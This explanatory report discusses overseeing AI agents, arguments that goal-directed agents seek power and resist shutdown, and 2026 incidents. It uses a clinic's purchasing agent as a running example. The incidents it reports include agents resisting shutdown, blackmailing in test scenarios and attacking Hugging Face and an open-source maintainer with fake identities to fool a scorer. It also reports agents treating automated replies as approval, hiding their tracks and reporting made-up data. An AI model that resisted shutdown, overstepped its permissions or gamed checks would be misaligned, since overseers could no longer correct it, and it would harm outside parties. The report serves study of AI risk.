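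Shavit and colleagues describe the same difficulty. They worry that approval could become a "rubber stamp", because a user with many decisions to approve has less time to consider each one. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. These are good reasons to expect approvals to fail, but they don't establish how often people approve harmful requests from agents. The white paper leaves open how to evaluate the effectiveness of human oversight.

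IMDA now advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. A reviewer who approves everything within two seconds is probably not reading, but a low refusal rate is ambiguous because a good agent would rarely need to be overruled. The clinic could learn more by adding a few deliberately wrong orders to the queue and counting how many the nurse stops.

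Agents' speed is a separate problem that a more attentive reviewer would not solve. According to IMDA, agents can act too quickly for oversight to detect and stop an unauthorised action before it does harm. Its framework accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. People can still read a log afterwards without slowing the agents, but Shavit and colleagues say that actions reviewed only in this way should be easier to reverse. Reading the log a few days later is soon enough to correct a mistaken password reset, but too late to stop a payment that has already left the account.

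A second AI system could monitor the first at the same speed. Shavit and colleagues estimate that using the same model as a monitor could double the cost of running it, or more if the monitor reasons at length. A cheaper monitor might miss problems. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page could also hijack both systems, since the monitor reads the same text as the agent.

The best response to these problems is to depend less on human attention. If the clinic's bank refuses any payment above £500, it will refuse the thousandth as reliably as the first, even if the nurse isn't paying attention. IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. People can then properly scrutinise the few decisions that still reach them. Dayos did roughly this when it kept its agent away from security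 changes.

Permissions still need careful design. A limit of £500 per payment, with no daily total, would let a faulty agent spend £50,000 in 100 payments. No spending limit will stop it from buying the wrong medicine at a reasonable price. Tight permissions also make an agent less useful, so a business whose agent is often blocked will be tempted to loosen them.

Shavit and colleagues also warn that as agents become more capable, one that was not trained to respect a restriction may look for another way to get the forbidden result. An agent that can send email, for example, could persuade somebody outside the company to take the action for it. Strictly controlling the agent's communications would help, though Shavit and colleagues doubt that current sandboxes can contain highly capable agents. A payment limit therefore protects the clinic much better against an agent that makes mistakes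 than against one that treats the limit as an obstacle to its goal.

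## Why pursuing goals is thought to make AI dangerous

An agent that orders medicines has no obvious reason to fight its own spending limit. The argument that a more capable agent might do so has four premises:

1. People cannot spell out everything they want from an agent and everything they would object to.
2. Training can give an agent a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.
3. Most goals give an agent a reason to keep running, gain resources and avoid correction.
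4. A capable enough agent can act on those reasons, even against people who try to stop it.

If all four are true, an agent could take control away from people without any ill will. Bengio and colleagues set out a version of this argument in 2025, and Bengio's claim that the catastrophic scenarios all require agents is based on it. Researchers have many small examples of badly specified and wrongly learned goals. They disagree much more about whether such goals would lead an agent to seek power.

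### Rewarding the wrong thing

Goal misspecification occurs when the objective that developers use in training fails to capture what they want. Thorstad (2026), a philosopher who rejects the larger argument, gives an example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. A simulated agent was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

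Developers can close that loophole, but they cannot foresee all the others. Bengio and colleagues expect the problem to grow with an agent's abilities, because a measure that tracks what people want can stop doing so when it is heavily optimised. They retell a story, probably invented, about a nail factory that was given a quota for the number of nails and made vast numbers of tiny, useless ones. When the quota changed to weight, the factory made huge nails that were just as useless.

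Thorstad replies that such stories assume an agent that takes instructions absurdly literally, while language models understand a good deal about what people value. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

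This is a good reply to the crudest stories about dangerous AI. An agent built on a modern model would probably "know" that the clinic does not want stolen amoxicillin. But an agent can represent what people want without pursuing it. The model's answer, like a reply to a safety questionnaire, is weak evidence of how an agent built on it would act.

### Learning the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is exactly right. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game and rewarded it only for doing so. The coin was usually at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the end anyway. Reaching the end and collecting the coin had earned the same reward during training, so the rewards did not favor the goal the researchers intended.

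Thorstad accepts that some of this will happen, but he expects broader training to make it less likely. He points out that many of the examples involve very simple systems and that misalignment can be trivial. For example, an agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous.

Broader training helps least with situations that developers cannot safely stage. They can move the coin around in a game, but they cannot easily give an agent a real chance to escape supervision and then correct it if it does. The agent may first get that chance when it is already in use.

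### Taking control of the reward

In reward tampering, an agent gets its reward by interfering with whatever delivers it. Bengio and colleagues compare this to training a bear with fish. A cub does tricks to get fish from its trainer, but a grown grizzly can simply take them. An AI agent's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and an agent that tampered would write the highest possible score there itself. This differs from the agent with the bucket, which exploited a bad measure.

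Tampering gives an agent a reason to protect itself. Suppose it collects one unit of reward a day by tampering, and each day there is a 10% chance that staff notice and switch it off. It can expect to collect about 10 units in total. If it cuts the daily chance to 1%, perhaps by hiding the tampering, it can expect about 100.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne showed in 2022 that if an agent can tamper with its reward, it earns the most reward over the long run by tampering and staying in operation so that it can continue. Bengio and colleagues cite this result and call its assumptions mild. But the result describes an agent that maximises its expected long-term reward, and trained agents may not do this. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Alexander Turner, who led the best-known mathematical work on power-seeking, has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward.

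The disagreement is about what reward does. A bear rewarded with fish can eat the fish, but a neural network gets nothing comparable from a number in memory. Training uses the number to adjust the network's weights, and the finished network might pursue something else or nothing in particular. Bengio and colleagues answer that an agent that understood its own training could conclude that the stored number explained all its past successes, and then pursue the number itself. This seems possible, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's result does not show that training produces such an agent.

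### Goals that help with other goals

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates, including survival, resources, information, greater intelligence and keeping one's final goals unchanged.

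The clinic's purchasing agent shows why pursuing goals is thought to make AI dangerous. It cannot keep the shelves full if someone switches it off, and it could keep them fuller with a bigger budget. If the nurse changes its instruction from "never run out" to "keep costs down", the shelves will sometimes be empty. The change works against the agent's current goal, even though the nurse has every right to make it.

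Bostrom infers that because such things would help with many goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad objects that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and that does not follow from the usefulness of power alone.

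### Four endings, one of them shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to give the argument a mathematical basis. A small case shows the main idea. Suppose an agent can reach any one of four end states, one of which is shutdown, and will then stay there for good. Suppose also that the agent's value for each end state comes independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have zero probability. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest value, so the best choice avoids shutdown three times in four. With 100 end states, it would avoid shutdown 99 times in 100.

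Turner and colleagues take any set of values and count the ways of rearranging them among the states, so the values need not be random. Four different values can be assigned to four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest value in six of these, and another end state has it in the other 18. In this sense, "most" goals favour avoiding shutdown.

They also define power, which is roughly the average value of the best an agent can do from a given state, across many possible goals:

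POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward for being in it now, and V* is the total reward the best policy would collect from there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and E averages over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state from which nothing else is reachable has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent choose between two permanent endings has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two random rewards.

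The theorems extend this reasoning to larger environments. If one state offers a copy of every option available in another, it has at least as much power for most rearrangements of the rewards. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will also tend to avoid any state it can never leave. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive over an immediate "game over", even though most of them are very different from the game's actual scoring.

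### Why the count does not predict trained systems

The theorems cover optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can see which state it is in. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that most real tasks hide some information and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expected their main conclusions to hold in those cases too, but they had not formalized when an agent that seeks power would disempower others.

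The more serious problem is the word "most", because developers do not choose an agent's values at random. If they train an agent to accept shutdown and the training works, it doesn't matter that 18 of the 24 rearrangements of its values would have made it resist. Thorstad compares this with a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person came close to becoming one.

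The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and which it can never leave. If the small case had nine Dreamland states alongside the three ordinary endings, the same reasoning would predict that the agent goes to Dreamland nine times in 12. Either this prediction is right and developers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or it is wrong because a sensible agent would treat all nine states as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to behaviour.

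A better defence of the worry relies on the goals developers usually give agents, rather than on the counting argument. These goals usually concern the outside world, and an agent can't order amoxicillin from Dreamland or after it has been shut down. This defence works for an open-ended goal such as keeping the clinic supplied. It is much weaker for "order 60 boxes, then stop", because once the order has arrived, shutdown no longer interferes with the goal.

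Later work has tried to bring the theory closer to trained systems. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the original theorems and extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* describes a 2022 extension by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli to a broader class of decision-makers. It also describes a 2023 paper in which Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argue that an agent with a learned goal that fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

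This set is more relevant than the set of all possible goals, since the agent in the coin game had a goal that fitted its training perfectly. But developers still need to know which of the goals that fit the training their methods tend to produce. *The Veto Variable* itself treats it as an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

### Gallow and Tarsney on random goals

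Even if goals were random, Bostrom's argument might prove less than he hoped. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes random desires and works out which choices they would favour. He finds a bias towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the case for expecting catastrophe is weak at best.

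He also proves that, in a choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. An agent choosing between shutdown and one other ending would therefore choose shutdown half the time. With four endings, the agent usually avoids shutdown only because there are three alternatives, and it avoids each of them just as often, with a probability of three in four. Thorstad adds Gallow's further point that disempowering people could remove some of an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to deal with.

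Tarsney defends part of the original idea. He measures an agent's power by the outcomes it can bring about and the probabilities it can give them. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival usually has this advantage over being shut down, because a running agent could still choose to do nothing. Having more money or computing power may also have this advantage over having less, although Tarsney says this requires more idealised assumptions.

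Gallow had warned that some ways of defining power guarantee that it is valuable, which would make the result uninteresting. Tarsney answers that his results also imply a willingness to take risks. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 0.5, staying in operation at 0.8 and some disaster at 0. It will risk the disaster to stay in operation as long as the chance of disaster is below 37.5%, because 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5.

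But Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents prefer. With four possible outcomes, suppose an agent must choose between two abilities:

- It can rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3.
- It can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

If any of three outcomes would meet an agent's goal but the fourth would not, the agent does better by ruling out the fourth. This guarantees a good outcome, whereas making one of the good outcomes more likely gives only a 5/6 chance of one. If only one outcome would meet its goal, the agent does better by making that outcome more likely, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Which ability gives an agent more power therefore depends on its goals.

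The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost anything it wants. An agent with nearly any goal would have reason to seek such power, unless the attempt required too great a sacrifice or the agent already expected to do well without it. Tarsney thinks the argument may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world of many strong rivals. He does not claim that real agents will have random goals, and he allows that their values might lead them to avoid power or use it well.

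Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions, but both find that agents with random goals would tend to keep their options open, and neither shows that training gives agents random goals. Tarsney's defence is a reason to take the risk seriously, especially for very capable agents, but not to forecast disaster with confidence.

Two other papers question steps in the argument that come before the mathematics. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs to explain what it is to "promote" a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, contrary to one of the biases that Gallow finds. If so, an agent would have less reason to resist a nurse who rewrites its instructions, though it might still resist being switched off.

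### What an agent would need to resist people

An agent with a reason to resist being switched off is dangerous only if it can act on that reason. The clinic's purchasing agent could do little to keep itself running, because it has only a capped bank account and a short list of suppliers. Bengio and colleagues worry about agents that could break into computers, copy themselves across the internet, obtain money and persuade people to act for them. They point out that "self-preservation" could mean preserving a set of goals, which a copy with the same goals would do as well as the original. If such a copy were running elsewhere, switching off one machine might achieve very little.

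Until robots can do most physical work, such an agent would depend on people for electricity and repairs. Bengio and colleagues reply that it could influence leaders or pay companies in the meantime. They expect that an agent weaker than the people around it would do best to cooperate and hide any conflicting goal until it could win. Good behaviour is therefore hard to interpret, because a safe agent and one waiting for an opportunity could behave identically. The theory is also hard to refute by observing behaviour, which is a reason to look for evidence inside models too.

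### Copying self-preservation from people

A model might learn to protect itself even if it was never rewarded for surviving, because the people whose writing it imitates want to stay alive. Suppose that in a story, an operator tells a machine he will switch it off in the morning. Many writers would have the machine plead, bargain or try to escape, so a model that predicts human writing well will give those continuations a high probability. They are only fiction in a chat window, but they could become actions if the model is connected to software that lets it send email and run commands.

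Human writing also contains plenty of kindness and restraint, and Thorstad says most people find world domination unappealing. A model that copied people faithfully might copy their scruples too. Bengio and colleagues answer that the prompt partly determines what kind of person a model imitates, and that developers cannot anticipate every prompt. They also fear that ordinary human flaws would be more dangerous in a system that could think faster than any person and run as many copies.

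An AI could therefore plausibly learn self-preservation through imitation, whether or not the power-seeking theorems apply, though imitation gives less reason to expect a drive for unlimited power. Because of this risk, Bengio and colleagues combine consequence-invariant training in Scientist AI with a separation of facts from claims in the data.

### Harms that need no agent

These arguments concern a system that works against the people in charge of it, and do not cover cases where a person with a harmful goal misuses a system's answers.

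Wrong predictions can hurt people even when everyone means well and the program isn't pursuing a harmful goal. If a program forecasts that a clinic will need 100 boxes of antibiotics in the winter and it needs 300, patients may go without treatment.

People can also rely too much on a system that is usually right. Suppose a program misses five of every 100 pneumonia cases on chest X-rays, and a doctor who checks every image catches four of those five, so together they miss one. If the doctor stops checking because the program is so good, they miss all five. Removing an AI system's goals would not prevent this, and could make it worse if doctors assumed that a system without goals makes no mistakes.

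## What tests and incidents show about AI agents

Suppose the clinic's purchasing agent empties the bank account. The agent might have learned a goal nobody intended, such as making its order log look impressive. It might have taken its assigned task too far and bought every box of amoxicillin it could find to keep the shelves from running out. The clinic might have given it too many permissions, or the agent might have misread 60 boxes as 6,000. The theory about goals predicts the first two kinds of failure, but the other two can happen with any software that has access to money.

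Researchers had already produced such failures in experiments, and in 2026 several happened to real organisations. Most had more than one cause.

### Blackmail and shutdown in invented settings

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments that gave models from several developers the role of a trusted employee, with a goal, considerable freedom to act and an obstacle in the way. According to Anthropic's summary, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer tested acted harmfully at least some of the time in these tests, through blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion.

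Anthropic also said it knew of no such case in real use. The experiments showed that models could behave this way when a harmful act would help them, but not how often an agent in an ordinary office would be in that situation or act harmfully in it.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested the prediction that agents will avoid being switched off. They gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get each new problem. The computer was due to shut down before the list was finished. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

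*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts this as some evidence that leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but objects that nothing harmful depended on the outcome. It interprets most of the results for the other models as evidence against widespread resistance, and finds no strong evidence that models resist when both the request to shut down and the reasons for it are clear.

The high figures also don't establish whether the models were protecting themselves or trying to finish the maths, which shutdown would have prevented. Researchers could separate the two motives by scheduling the shutdown for after the last problem. A model that had interfered only to finish the maths would then allow the shutdown, while one that was protecting itself would still interfere. Either motive would make it harder for staff to stop a model partway through a task.

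### Nineteen actions on the live internet

A hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally produced a more realistic result. In July 2026, AISI told agents to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the 122 runs took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and Sol took the other two in a single run.

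In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people. One left messages offering to cooperate with other agents, and some of those agents later found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly prevented by alert people rather than a technical barrier.

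AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The instructions named the networks agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. OpenAI pointed out that they did not explain how agents could use the open internet. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led the agent to conclude no permitted solution existed. This doesn't fully explain what happened, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

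AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and the deception was a by-product of its persistence. AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, leaves it unclear how far the model recognised that its targets were real. If the agent took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, it made a different mistake than if it knew he was a person, but he had to deal with the same malicious code either way.

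### A simulated version with GPT-6 Astra

AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time in a simulation with no live targets. The test looked for supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. The cyber classifiers were again switched off. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated internet target.

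Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, so the 29.2% figure partly reflects the fact that no person was there to answer.

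AISI's main caveat was that the model might have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. This could have made the figure too high or too low, because a model might behave better in what appears to be a test, or worse when it appears that nobody can get hurt.

OpenAI's own tests were more favourable, finding Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* relays figures from one simulation, in which Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. Sol received 73. Astra's flagged actions included creating users directly in a database and changing a script in a way that bypassed a safeguard.

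The two sets of results are compatible because AISI looked for a particular kind of attack in a setting likely to produce it, while OpenAI sampled office work in which an attack would rarely help. Astra could be the more dangerous model in a hacking exercise even if it is the safer one for handling a clinic's accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

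### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident also began with a hacking test. In July 2026 OpenAI was running several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI later invited staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. They spent six days at the company and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

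The creators of ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of its exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents that were given one of these, without knowing it was impossible, began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages through an internal system. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the exercises. They had read a paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check how they had obtained the strings, so they tried to fool it.

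The agents' search for clues about the scorer led them to Hugging Face. On 11 July hundreds of them joined an attack on its systems. They reached private database records and private code, which they shared with one another. About 700 agents took part in all. Early on 12 July most stopped running, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. METR concluded in August that their break-in at another company seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. Many agents were confident that their exercise had no legitimate answer. But OpenAI had not switched on the check they were worried about, and they could have got full marks by submitting the strings they already had.

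METR's finding about motive helps identify the cause. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit a given weakness, so an honest "no" would have been useful, but the agents pursued a passing score. Their instructions clearly limited them to that weakness, and METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical before joining it. They behaved like the agent in the video game that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behaviour's emergence to May and called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

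The security failures were serious too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails in the company's products would have detected the activity as unsafe, but those guardrails weren't protecting Hugging Face.

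The transcripts offer mixed evidence on instrumental goals. To pass a test, the agents gathered logins, computing resources and wider internet access, much as the theory predicts. Yet some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. One agent with a large remaining budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that valued its own continued operation above all else would not have agreed. One OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* reports that at least one agent refused to join the attack after judging it malicious.

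METR's account has limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with METR and could redact non-public information, though METR said it had flagged any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it.

### Other intrusions and some ordinary errors

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during the company's own hacking tests. Help Net Security reports that a misconfiguration had left a third-party test environment connected to the open internet. Without this unintended access, the models could not have reached the organisations. If they mistook the real systems for part of the exercise, they may have been following their instructions as well as they could.

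In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security. A statistics portal is not a store of patient records, and his confirmation is not evidence that anyone's medical details were exposed. It is also unclear from his confirmation whether the agent was pursuing an unintended goal or an assigned task.

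Most mistakes by agents are much less dramatic. On 4 July, a week before the Hugging Face attack, agents at OpenAI overloaded an internal software store they were misusing, and it stopped working. The agents gained nothing from the outage, and the company paused some evaluations while it investigated.

During METR's own investigation, agents made what appear to be plain errors. One of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that it used for analysis left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two datasets. An agent asked to summarise a business's sales could easily make the same errors. METR found no specific evidence that its analysis agents were lying, but said that it could not rule this out and might not have noticed, so calling such cases "plain error" sometimes involves a guess about motive.

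### Sorting the cases by cause

The table gives the most likely main cause of each case. The entries are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Case | Main cause | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's blackmail scenarios | An assigned goal pursued too far | An invented setting in which a harmful act would help |
| Schlatter's shutdown tests | Probably an assigned task pursued too far | Possibly unclear instructions; self-preservation remains possible |
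| AISI's July runs | An assigned task pursued too far | Open internet access, filters switched off, some faulty prompts |
| GPT-6 Astra in simulation | An assigned task pursued too far | Filters switched off, an automated reply taken as approval |
| Hugging Face | A goal nobody intended: getting a pass from the scorer | Impossible exercises, weak isolation, missed warnings |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Excessive permissions | A task that called for hacking |
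| Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR's analysis agents | Plain error | More material than people could check |

Whether an agent pursued an unintended goal or took its task too far depends on how the task is described. OpenAI's agents took their task too far if it was to pass the test, but they pursued an unintended goal if it was to find out whether one weakness could be exploited. Either way, the harm came from agents that kept trying after the permitted routes had failed. A system that only answered questions could have said that the exercise was impossible and stopped. These cases therefore support Bengio's worry about goal-directed systems, though none of the agents came close to the permanent loss of control that he fears most.

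Permissions mattered in every intrusion, but restricting an agent's access prevents harm only as long as the restriction holds. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error in a later AISI test put two Astra models further inside a simulated network than the researchers had intended. The error made the test easier but exposed no one outside, because internet access was off. By contrast, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet even though the company had meant to keep them off it.

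### What remains of the sceptics' objections

The events of July 2026 involved real parties, Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer. This answers much of the objection critics could raise to the 2025 experiments, that the scenarios were contrived and no agent had behaved this way outside them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two outside testers found further attempts to compromise third-party systems, some of them successful. Part of the objection remains, because an agent may have thought it was still inside an exercise.

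Badly designed tests are also partly to blame. Impossible exercises pushed OpenAI's agents towards cheating, and faulty prompts did the same at AISI. Better tests would probably have produced fewer incidents. But agents at work will also be given impossible tasks, such as ordering a medicine that no supplier has in stock, and a safe agent should report the failure. In July AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the problem is not confined to a few faulty prompts.

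Evidence from 2026 weakens the objection that instructions invited the behaviour. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions to use only the specified weakness, and Astra sometimes attacked simulated outside targets after AISI had explicitly ruled them out. AISI's July runs are less conclusive because nobody had told those agents how they could use the internet.

Sceptics still have a good argument that the best-documented incidents do not reflect ordinary use. In those incidents, developers or testers had asked agents to hack something and had removed or reduced the usual safeguards. AISI said that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. An agent that orders antibiotics for a clinic is not asked to hack anything, and OpenAI's figures for office work suggest that serious misbehaviour there is uncommon. The clinic therefore has reason to worry less about its purchasing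 agent than the headlines suggest. However, organisations like Hugging Face can still be harmed by tests they never agreed to join.

### Why incident counts do not give a rate

Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents, and it is tempting to read a rising count as a sign that agents are becoming more dangerous. The count depends on at least three things:

reported incidents = number of runs × chance of an incident per run × chance that someone notices and reports it

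An incident database can grow faster even as each agent run becomes less risky. Suppose agents complete 100,000 runs in a year, one run in 1,000 causes an incident, and people report 10% of incidents. The database gains ten entries. The next year, agents complete a million runs, the chance that a run causes an incident falls by half, and people report 20% of incidents. The database gains 100 entries.

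Incident counts also depend on what qualifies as an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that builds its entries from news coverage, with AI-generated summaries. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) covers the launch of a model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), added four days later, covers the same model's hacking abilities and complaints that it had cited earlier mathematics poorly. The monitor includes hazards as well as incidents, so both entries may meet its rules, but counting them as two accidents involving agents would measure press interest rather than accidents. A database built from news will also miss incidents that go unreported, such as a clinic quietly writing off 60 unwanted boxes.

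Even for a well-documented incident, the participation rate depends on which agents are counted. About 58% of the agents that used the message board took part in the Hugging Face attack (700 of 1,200). Among 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, METR found that over 90% joined. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the total was 30,000, about 2% took part. The first two rates describe agents that had already found others to cheat with, while the last is closer to the chance that a newly launched agent would end up in the attack.

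In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. This is not a reliable estimate of the chance per run, because the runs were not independent. Some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, and most of the actions belonged to one connected episode. If the first agent had solved the exercise quickly, the number of runs with unsanctioned actions might have been far lower.

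To estimate the risk in ordinary use, researchers would need to know how many agents are running, what they are doing and how carefully people check their work. OpenAI's simulation of one workplace provides a known total of 54,218 tasks. Comparable figures for real workplaces would have to come mostly from the companies that run the agents, because they have the logs, but those companies also have the most to lose from publishing them.

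## How fast AI agents are being adopted

Adoption of AI agents can mean the number of agents released, the number of firms that use any, the amount of work handed over, or the autonomy that people allow. Reports of fast adoption often give one of these figures and leave readers to assume the others, though these can differ widely. Suppose an accounting company adds a purchasing agent to software that 10,000 clinics use. If 2,000 of them try it, 20% of the clinics use an agent. If each of those lets it place one order in 20, agents handle about 1% of all the clinics' orders. If a nurse still approves every order, the agents buy nothing on their own authority.

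Companies have released agents quickly. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) dates the first coding assistant with agentic features to 2024 and says that virtually every major AI provider released a coding agent in the spring of 2025. But a release does not mean that people use the agent, and many agents do not last. *AI Agent Statistics* (Sellers, 2026) reports that 71% of respondents said fewer than half of their department's agents reached long-term production.

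### Firms that use agents

McKinsey, a consultancy, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026 about how far their organisations used AI agents in each part of the business. It defined agents as systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. The resulting report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling agents, which means going beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%.

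Most of the growth among large organisations seems to have come from those that were already trying agents. The share with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%, while the share still experimenting or running pilots fell from 43% to 33%. An organisation counts as scaling agents even if it does so in just one function. Among organisations of all sizes, 12% were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, according to McKinsey figures cited in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

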